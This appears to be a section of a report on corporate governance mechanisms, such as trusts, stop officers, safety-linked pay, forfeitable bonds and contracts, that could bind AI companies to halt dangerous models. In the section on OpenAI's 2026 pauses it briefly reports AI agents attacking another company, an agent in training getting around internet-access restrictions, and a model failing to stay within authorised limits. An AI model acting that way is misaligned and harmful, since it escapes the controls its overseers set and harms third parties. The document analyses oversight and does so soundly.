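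## Do the structures of Anthropic and OpenAI bind any better, and could a listed company adopt them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both weakened their investors' power to punish a costly halt, but neither company's structure forces it to stop. Each structure lets a small group choose directors, so a halt depends on what that group and its directors want. Microsoft could copy parts of these arrangements, but stock-exchange rules probably prevent it from copying the most important part, a separate body that elects most of the board.

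### The balancing duty

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, says the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

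Such a board could cancel a model and announce that humanity matters more than profit, with much less legal risk than Microsoft's board would face. But Delaware's statute doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. In the running example, releasing the model earns the company $60 billion and exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $400 billion (2% of $20,000 billion). The directors would have to consider that loss, but if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, a court would accept a decision to release the model unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The directors could argue that the engineers' 2% was too high, or that a rival was about to release something just as dangerous, and they would probably win.

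Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, the ones who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's public offering, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a pension fund could easily own.

### Who controls Anthropic now?

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special Class T share that elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company.

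The outside lawyers who designed the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would bring together experts in AI and ethics. Its four members in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The fifth seat was empty. These distinguished members would depend heavily on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

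Anthropic's trustees cannot order the company to stop a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* To stop a model, they would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them, and the board would then have to overrule management.

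Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the other special share, Class F, through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other three directors. Any four founders can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no four agree, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. Between them, the founders and the trust choose the whole board, and public shareholders cannot outvote either.

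Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the founders' share will eventually expire. If the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without paying for it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

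It is less clear how well the trust is protected from Anthropic's own stockholders. Anthropic's original design let large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It added in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that much would depend on an agreement Anthropic had not published.

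The public offering has since changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. If he is right, an impatient hedge fund has almost no chance of removing the trust, but the founders could remove it with their staff's support.

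### The OpenAI Foundation's rights

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business now belongs to a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them. It also received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, while Microsoft held about 27%.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, negotiated conditions with OpenAI. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can demand safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over a particular model.

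The committee has explicit power to halt releases, but that power might not cover a dangerous training run. Most of the Foundation's directors have also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so they would often be reviewing decisions they had helped to make. The Foundation's charitable work also depends on OpenAI's value, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in Anthropic. At the 2025 valuation, a halt that cut OpenAI's share price by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion.

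A public listing could change the Foundation's position. In September, OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, but gave no date and announced no decision. OpenAI does not appear to have published terms for a listing. Until it files a prospectus, outsiders cannot know whether the Foundation would keep all its rights.

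### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier structure gave its nonprofit board even clearer control. The board used that control on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no board seat and no vote.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Many expected to sell some of their OpenAI shares in a planned deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

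*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the outcome to "superstakeholders", its term for employees, suppliers and others who hold large stakes in a start-up's future profits. An AI developer needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, so these groups can make its board back down without casting a vote if they threaten to withdraw what the company cannot replace.

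Anthropic's accounts strengthen the argument. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic can manage the $69.8 billion due within a year, because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering. But it could hardly pay the rest if it stopped growing. Spending on extra computing power already affects its results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links it to a quarterly loss.

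Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Most of these shares carry no votes, but both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power and could influence it by renegotiating those contracts.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each co-founder also holds more than 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken the personal motive, but each would still keep about $4 billion.

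A good reply to the superstakeholder argument is that employees and suppliers can defeat a board only if they want the same thing and have somewhere else to go. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they told the staff very little, and a law firm's later review found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. A board that could show its engineers a model evading shutdown would have a much better chance of keeping them. Holding equity did not stop employees at Google and Microsoft from protesting against military uses of their work. Suppliers' interests also differ, since Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's and would win some of Anthropic's customers during a halt.

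This reply works best for a short halt backed by alarming evidence. Over a year or two, researchers who disagreed could leave one at a time, and the company would still have to pay for computing power. A halt before about May 2027 would meet particularly strong resistance, because until then many employees will have most of their wealth in stock they cannot sell. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day.

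### Anthropic relaxes its promise and OpenAI stops some of its work

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and, Semafor reported, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections.

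The trust did not prevent this change. Its appointees apparently did not yet form a majority of the board, since the fourth, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, joined only in April. Perhaps the trustees agreed with it anyway. The trust can protect Anthropic's mission as the trustees understand it, but they may honestly decide that the mission requires dropping a particular promise.

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made another promise, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure. This is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets the company continue when a rival is close. Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic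 will not slow frontier development by itself. As at Microsoft, an executive has promised more in speech than the company has in writing.

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and operation with tools of its most capable models. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

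The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer will sometimes give up revenue over a safety problem. It is less clear that OpenAI's structure caused them. Its agents had already attacked another company, so the likely consequences of continuing were unusually obvious, and OpenAI could still sell the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It is also unclear whether the Foundation's safety committee demanded any of the pauses. Meta, which has neither a foundation nor a trust, delayed a model around the same time. Still, OpenAI had no listed shares that could fall that afternoon, and it put off that risk by ruling out a 2026 listing.

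### The ice cream maker with two boards

A mission board can also lose a dispute with an owner who controls the rest of the company. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission. Unilever kept control of Ben & Jerry's finances and operations.

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, failed to get an emergency order blocking the sale, and settled. It sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its public statements on Gaza. In late 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as a new company, Magnum, which introduced board membership rules that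 made the chair ineligible to continue.

The independent board had legal rights under a contract but still lost much of its influence. Unilever could sell assets, choose managers and control budgets while the legal dispute continued. At an AI company, a dispute that took a year to settle might easily outlast the model's commercial life.

Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects a majority of the parent company's own board, with no corporate owner like Unilever above it. Microsoft could, without a shareholder vote, move its AI division into a subsidiary with an independent safety board. But the Unilever case counts against this option, because Microsoft would still own the computers, pay the engineers and be able to move the work back to another division.

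### What could Microsoft adopt?

Microsoft has four more serious options. The table assumes that its articles of incorporation do not demand a larger vote than Washington law does.

| Change | Vote required | Can dissenting shareholders demand cash? | Stock-exchange limits | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a social purpose corporation | Two-thirds of all votes | Yes | No special limit | Shareholders, by another two-thirds vote |
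| Add a safety clause to the articles | Majority of all votes | Usually no | None if voting rights stay the same | The board and a majority of all votes, or more if the clause says so |
| Give a trust a special share | Possibly none, if the board uses preferred stock that it can already issue | Usually no | Nasdaq would probably reject a right to elect most directors | The trust, or whoever the share's terms allow |
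| Create a class with extra votes | Majority of all votes | Usually no | Nasdaq's rules forbid it | Mainly the holders of the new class |

The directors of a Washington social purpose corporation may give weight to the social purposes in its articles. If they reasonably believe a decision promotes those purposes, the law treats it as in the corporation's best interests. That rule would largely protect a Microsoft board that openly cancelled a model for humanity's sake. It would not require the board to cancel anything, because by default directors may consider the social purposes but don't have to, whereas directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must at least balance the interests.

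The vote would be extremely difficult to win. It would need the support of two-thirds of all Microsoft's shares, or about 4.95 billion. At recent annual meetings, shareholders have cast only about 5 billion votes for or against a typical proposal, since many small investors do not vote. Unless turnout rose, about 99% of votes cast would have to be in favor.

Washington law also lets shareholders who oppose the conversion demand the fair value of their shares in cash. If holders of 5% did so, Microsoft would owe about $184 billion, slightly more than its operations generated in the 2026 financial year. If the share price held steady, most would have little reason to do this because they could sell their shares. If the price fell after the announcement, demanding the earlier value could become attractive, and directors would have to allow for that before calling a vote.

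Delaware law is more permissive. Since 2020, a Delaware company has been able to become a public benefit corporation with the approval of a majority of its outstanding voting shares, and shareholders who object have no special right to demand cash for their shares. Veeva Systems, a listed software company, converted in 2021 with almost unanimous support from those who voted. Amazon could try the same. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to approve the change himself.

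For a stop pledge, a clause in the articles would be more useful than a general mission. It might read, "The corporation shall not continue training a model that has evaded shutdown in two successive tests until it passes a specified retest." Management can rewrite the safety framework alone, but to remove the clause the board would have to propose an amendment and win a majority of all outstanding votes, which is about three-quarters of the votes usually cast. A shareholder could also ask a court to stop the company from breaking the clause.

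Lawyers would understandably dislike such a clause. A test written in 2026 might be useless by 2028, and a company that needed a shareholder vote to correct it could be stuck with a bad rule for months. If the clause let the board update the test, the board could also weaken it. One compromise would be to fix the duty to stop in the articles and let the board only tighten the test, though people would argue about what counts as tightening.

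A special share could protect the clause from both the board and the shareholders. Microsoft's articles already allow the board to issue preferred stock on terms it chooses, so it might be able to give one share to a trust without a shareholder vote. The main obstacle is Nasdaq's voting-rights rule, which bars a listed company from disparately reducing the votes of its existing common shareholders. A share that elected most of the directors would break that rule. A share that carried only a veto over changes to the safety clause would have a better chance, though Nasdaq might object to that too. Shareholders could also sue, arguing that the directors were protecting themselves from the company's owners.

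Listed companies can have such vetoes. The British government holds a special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce that gives it a say over the sale of the nuclear business. But the government created the share when it privatised the company in 1987, before investors bought any stock.

The last option, a class of shares with extra votes, would suit Microsoft poorly even if Nasdaq didn't prohibit it, because Microsoft no longer has a founder in charge to receive the votes. If they went to Nadella, the company's pledge would depend on him and then on whoever inherited or bought his shares. If they went to all long-term holders, the large index funds, which seldom use the power they already have, would gain more of it.

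### Why founders can do this before listing

Before a company lists, its founders often have most of the votes, and the other investors are few enough to negotiate with. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share before the offering. Those shareholders had reason to agree because they wanted the listing to happen and hoped to sell at a high price.

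New shareholders then buy knowing the terms. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned them it might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public benefit, even if this reduced the near-term value of their shares. Someone who bought after reading this would struggle to claim that a later halt had broken a promise of profit. Stock exchanges accept unequal voting rights that exist when a company lists because no existing public shareholder loses anything.

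Such terms have not deterred investors. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, about 34% above the offer price, even though buyers could not outvote the founders. Investors might have paid even more for shares with more voting power, but the offering still succeeded.

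Microsoft's shareholders bought one vote with every share, so a board that asked them to give some of that power to a trust would have to explain what they would get in return. A safer world might be a good answer for a fund that owns the whole market, but an investor who owns only Microsoft would probably want to know how often the trustees expected to use their power.

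## Which other devices could tie a public company's hands?

A listed company can make its stop pledge harder to break without changing its shares or legal form. It can use what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. The devices AI companies have begun to use, such as safety committees and outside evaluators, mainly make a breach easier to notice. A large sum of money that the company would forfeit could change its decision about whether to break the pledge, but no AI developer appears to have put one up.

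### An officer or committee with authority to stop

Microsoft's board could require a named officer to sign off before each new stage of training and before release. If the officer refused, only the full board could overrule the refusal, and it would have to record who voted to overrule and why. Washington law lets a board delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors, so a committee could also hold this authority.

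In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) compare the power to halt a project to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. They distinguish this power from a right to recommend a halt, which is all most safety staff have. They also want the person who challenges a project to have pay and promotion prospects that don't depend on the project going ahead.

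A stop officer does not lose a bonus when the company forgoes profit by stopping, and directors who overrule her in writing take a personal risk if she turns out to be right. She does not reduce the forgone profit itself, G. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can already halt a release, but Microsoft's published framework gives no board committee that power.

Such a post can fail if it is left empty, as has happened in banking. Federal Reserve rules require large American banks to have a chief risk officer who reports both to the chief executive and to a board committee. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. To make the power effective, a company would have to require work to stop whenever the post is empty.

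### Executive pay tied to safety

Microsoft already ties some executive pay to security. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the emails of senior American officials through Microsoft's cloud, and a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the company's directors to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, and they gave him $5.2 million, about half of what the bonus formula would have given. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, because his stock awards grew. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that from July 2024 cybersecurity would determine a third of the part of each senior leader's bonus that is based on individual performance.

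According to the German market report *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*, financial results determined 70% of Nadella's cash bonus for the 2025 financial year, and the board's assessment of his operational performance determined the other 30%. For other executives the split was even. Nadella scored 117% of target on the financial part and 151.67% on the operational part, and received $9.5 million, which implies a target of about $7.5 million. Microsoft told shareholders in its 2025 proxy statement that it had changed the operational measures to emphasise its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. But the 151.67% covers three categories together, so shareholders cannot tell from it how well the board thought he had done on security.

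If security made up a third of the operational part, it accounted for 10% of the target bonus, or about $750,000. That is less than 1% of the $96.5 million he earned that year. A 10% fall in Microsoft's share price would cost him about $24 million, or 32 times the $750,000 tied to security. His stock awards also give him a reason to avoid a halt, because their size depends partly on how Microsoft's shares perform against the S&P 500.

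The latest pay figures also suggest that a single measure has little effect. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that a 5% fall in Xbox content revenue pulled down Nadella's bonus for the 2026 financial year. The bonus still rose from the year before, to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. A safety measure with a similar weight would hardly influence a decision about a model worth billions.

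A stronger design would hold back a large block of stock for several years and cancel it if an independent panel found that the company had broken its pledge. If Nadella had $50 million at risk and the panel had an even chance of catching a breach, he would expect to lose $25 million by breaking the pledge. That would roughly offset the 10% fall in the share price. The board could also leave the effects of a safety halt out of the comparison with the S&P 500.

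Annual bonuses reward people before the consequences of their decisions are known. Microsoft's 2025 financial year ended on 30 June, and within weeks hackers were exploiting flaws in its SharePoint software to break into government agencies. Microsoft has a policy for recovering pay after restated accounts or misconduct, but ignoring a voluntary safety framework probably would not count as misconduct. No frontier developer appears to make executives forfeit pay for breaking a stop pledge.

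### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Herrera reports that the evaluators would verify its safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI made the same commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said only that the direction was right and the details needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

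These evaluators would raise L, the penalty for breaking a pledge, by making a breach more likely to be discovered. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of discovery left an expected penalty of only $1.5 billion. If evaluators raised that chance to 80%, the expected penalty would be $4.8 billion, still far below the company's $60 billion potential gain. Evaluators work much better when discovery also triggers a large financial loss.

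Outside evaluators may also miss things, even with full access. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A newly arrived outsider might have done no better. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search about 141,000 records of past evaluations. An evaluator therefore needs the time and computing power to search old records, as well as permission to read them.

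The evaluators may also lack independence. If the company pays them and can end their contract, they have a reason to go easy on it. If the company can also decide what they publish, the public may never learn that they disagreed. Nuclear regulation is a stronger model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, keeps its own inspectors at every operating American nuclear plant and can order a reactor to shut down. The AI evaluators would have the same kind of access as those inspectors, but no power to order a shutdown.

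Microsoft does not appear to have matched the pledge by early December. Suleyman raised further practical obstacles, telling Herrera that companies would have to agree on when the scheme would begin and settle details with regulators. Those are real problems, but two competitors still committed first and worked out the details later.

Microsoft has instead started an AI Transparency Initiative with more than 40 organizations, including Adobe, Mastercard and Volvo Cars. Microsoft (2026) says that companies often can't reconstruct what happened between a request to a model and the result, or independently check a model's account of its own behavior. Better records would help customers notice a misbehaving model and perhaps leave, which adds a little to L. But the initiative deals with models that customers already use, whereas an embedded evaluator could see a failed test during training and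 whether anyone at the company acted on it.

### Contracts that let an outsider enforce the stop

A contract can let an outsider enforce in court a policy that Microsoft could otherwise rewrite. Microsoft might agree with a large customer not to release a model that fails a specified shutdown test. If it broke the agreement, the customer could claim damages, which would add to L, or ask a judge to forbid the release. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a contract as the step between a company's published rules and a law, because it gives an outsider the power to stop the company.

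The choice of outsider matters because whoever holds the right can usually waive it. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of disaster exposed outsiders to an expected loss of $400 billion. If the right belonged to one customer who would bear a thousandth of that loss, or $400 million, the company could offer it $1 billion to waive the right and still keep most of the $60 billion profit. Both would be better off, but everyone else would still face the danger.

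An insurer could make its cover conditional on Microsoft keeping the pledge, as insurers have long required inspections of factory boilers. But an insurer that has promised to pay at most $1 billion expects to lose only $20 million from a 2% risk of disaster, however severe the disaster is. So it would be more useful as an inspector than as the only holder of the right to stop. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident may be uninsurable, so some of the most important risks might have no insurer.

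A government represents more of the people at risk, so it has less reason to sell a waiver cheaply. But it may have other reasons to want the model. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop limits on military uses of its AI. A charity whose only purpose is to enforce the pledge might be a better holder if the contract forbids it to accept money for a waiver.

Another way to bring in outsiders is to offer the company a benefit it could lose. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes private certifiers that a government would authorise and supervise. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standard would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models. The scheme would require a new statute.

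Losing the certificate would add to L, but the legal protection would reduce E, the company's expected loss from going on, by removing some of the damages it might owe. Which effect is larger depends on how widely the certificate applies. If it covered only the dangerous model, the company would lose little more by breaking the rules than it would have lost without the scheme. If it covered the whole company, one breach would expose every product to lawsuits. Ball's preference for supervising companies instead of individual models suggests the certificate would cover the whole company. The protection he proposes covers misuse by customers, so a company would presumably remain liable for a model that escaped control without anyone's help.

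No frontier developer appears to have given an outsider a contractual right to enforce a stop. But Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence. A similar panel could decide whether a model had failed a shutdown test.

### A bond that the company would forfeit

With a forfeitable bond, the company hands money to an independent holder before it faces the difficult decision. If an arbitrator finds that the company broke its pledge, the holder gives the money to a third party, perhaps a fund for AI safety research. If the company keeps the pledge until an agreed date, it gets the money back.

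Suppose that going on is worth $10 billion to a company, after subtracting its other expected losses. Call this amount V, the bond B, and the chance that someone both detects a breach and proves it p. A company that looks only to its own money will stop if

**p × B > V**

If cheating would gain the company $10 billion and p, the chance that it would lose the bond for cheating, is 0.5, the bond must exceed $20 billion. A $15 billion bond would be larger than the gain but would still fail to deter cheating, because the company would expect to lose only $7.5 billion.

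| Chance of detection and proof | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion |
| 80% | $12.5 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion |

If embedded evaluators raised the chance from 50% to 80%, the company could therefore put up $7.5 billion less. Clearer rules would help in the same way, because an arbitrator can more easily establish a breach of "no release after two failed shutdown tests" than of Microsoft's promise to pause when it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk.

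The arbitrator might also punish an innocent company. If there is a 5% chance of this, deterrence depends on how much more likely the company is to lose the bond if it continues than if it stops. The bond would then have to exceed $10 billion divided by 0.45, or about $22.2 billion. An honest company would also face an expected cost of roughly $1.1 billion from the 5% risk, which is a good reason to insist on careful arbitration.

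Microsoft could afford a $20 billion bond. Its net income was $36.6 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to RTTNews' *Microsoft Q3 Profit Rises As Revenue Grows* (2026), so the bond would equal a little more than half of one quarter's profit. The holder could keep the money in government debt and pass the interest on to Microsoft. If Microsoft would otherwise have earned three percentage points more on the money, the bond would cost it $600 million a year for as long as it kept its promise.

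For the one-year halt estimated earlier, continuing development instead was worth $7.5 billion to the company in the middle case, after allowing for a 2% chance of a $100 billion accident. If a breach had a 50% chance of being detected and proved, a bond of more than $15 billion would be enough to deter it. But the bond would have to grow as models became more valuable. A later model worth $60 billion to the company would require a bond of more than $120 billion, and the board would have to agree to the increase just when the promise was becoming expensive to keep.

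American courts might refuse to enforce the forfeiture. Contract law generally lets parties set damages in advance only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a research fund loses nothing when Microsoft trains a model. Lawyers could try to avoid the problem by making the transfer a condition of a trust instead of damages for breach. They could also argue that $20 billion is small compared with the harm the pledge is meant to prevent. Nobody knows how a court would treat a corporate safety bond this large.

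Coal mining shows why someone else should hold the money that backs a company's promise. Since 1977, federal law has required coal companies to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. Some states let large companies guarantee the work themselves if their finances looked strong. When Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, regulators had to negotiate over guarantees that had no separate money behind them.

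### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a related promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The main purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, but the clause would also reduce the profit a company forgoes by stopping. If the company had to give away half of a $60 billion gain, G would fall to $30 billion.

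At present the clause would have no such effect, because its threshold of one percent of world output is too high. That is roughly $1.2 trillion, about nine times Microsoft's profit in its 2026 financial year. Microsoft would owe nothing even if a model added $60 billion to its present earnings. A lower threshold would affect ordinary profits, and shareholders would resist that much more strongly than a promise about wealth they may never see.

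OpenAI once had a similar limit. From 2019 it capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap, which suggests that such a promise may not last if the company and its investors can renegotiate it as large profits get closer.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A company could promise to stop if its main competitors also stop, which would reduce G. In the running example, the company gave up $60 billion by halting alone, and $40 billion of that went to rivals. If they halted too, G would fall to $20 billion. That is less than the $26 billion total of E and L for a company liable up to its full value, so such a company would stop when its rivals did.

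In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an early promise of this general kind. It said it would stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI kept the power to decide which projects qualified.

The wording of a conditional promise can make it useless. If every company promises to stop only after the others have stopped, none of them has to stop. A workable version would name the companies and the test, and all the obligations would start on the same day, once an outside body confirmed that every company had signed. Adding companies makes the pact more valuable but also more likely to fail. If each of five rivals has an 80% chance of keeping its word, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is only 33%.

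Companies would also need some way to check one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites under their 1987 treaty. Evaluators embedded in AI developers could do some of this checking without revealing one company's secrets to another.

Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a safety pact between AI companies. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products risk violating it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. An AI safety pact would have a much better purpose, but it would still be an agreement between rivals to delay a technology.

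A good purpose may not protect a safety agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had chosen competition, and the engineers could not replace that choice with their own view of public safety. Courts allow many industry safety standards, and an AI company could try to argue that a narrow testing standard is different from a ban on bidding. A general agreement to slow AI development would be harder to defend.

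Each company could instead publish its own conditional promise without consulting the others. That carries less antitrust risk, but a public offer to stop if competitors do the same might still look like an invitation to collude. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive used an earnings call to signal terms for ending a price war.

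Ball suggests that a government body or private intermediary could handle safety information for the developers, because sharing it directly might raise antitrust problems. Herrera reports that AI executives have said they would need the government's consent for a joint slowdown. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but private parties could still sue, so an exemption from Congress would give firmer protection. But President Trump called the disaster scenarios exaggerated when the subject came up in September.

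### Can today's board bind the next one?

Most of these devices last only as long as the people in charge want to keep them.

| Device | Who could undo it |
|---|---|
| Stop officer or committee | A majority of the board |
| Safety-linked pay | The board or its compensation committee, at least for future awards |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, when their agreement lets it end their access |
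| Stop right in a contract | The company and the holder of the right, acting together |
| Forfeitable bond | Nobody before the agreed date, if its terms are irrevocable |
| Conditional promise | The company alone, unless it has signed a binding contract |

A board that wants a more permanent commitment will meet a legal objection, because directors are supposed to manage the company and shareholders are supposed to be able to replace them. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), Mentor Graphics was trying to take over Quickturn and planned to replace its board. Quickturn's directors responded with a rule that stopped a newly elected board from removing the company's poison pill for six months if doing so would help a bidder that had backed the new directors. Delaware's Supreme Court struck the rule down because it took away the new directors' power over a fundamental matter, the possible sale of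 the company.

In the *Moelis* case, the investment bank Moelis & Company had agreed just before its 2014 listing to get its founder Ken Moelis's approval for 18 kinds of decision. In February 2024 Travis Laster, the judge who later dismissed McRitchie's suit against Meta's directors, ruled that these approval rights were invalid because they were in a separate agreement rather than the company's charter. Delaware's statute puts the board in charge unless the charter provides otherwise.

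Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of its corporation law, in force since August 2024, lets a company promise current or prospective stockholders by contract that it won't take certain actions, or will get someone's approval first. The company must get something in return that its board considers sufficient, and the contract can't include terms that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. The state's Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling in January 2026 because the shareholder had sued too late.

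Amazon, Alphabet or Meta could probably use section 122(18) to sign a stop agreement with a nonprofit that owned some of the company's stock. The directors would still owe their usual duties in signing it. A shareholder might argue that they had given away too much of their judgment, or had done so to protect themselves. The directors would therefore need a good record of why the agreement helped the company.

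Microsoft is in a weaker position because it is a Washington corporation. Washington's statute also puts the board in charge, subject to the articles and to certain shareholder agreements, which need every shareholder's consent and are not designed for listed companies. The state does not appear to have an equivalent of section 122(18), and its courts could find *Quickturn* persuasive. A private agreement giving a safety organisation a veto over Microsoft's training runs would therefore be open to challenge.

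Ordinary commercial contracts are much safer. Nobody seriously doubts that Microsoft's next board must honor its $194.1 billion of purchase commitments, even if the new directors think the company ordered too many data centres. A stop condition in an insurance policy or a loan would look more like these contracts than like the rule in *Quickturn*, especially if the board could still choose to proceed and pay. A bond has the same advantage, because the new directors could still decide to train the model, though they would lose the $20 billion their predecessors had put up.

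### False alarms, and rivals who go on

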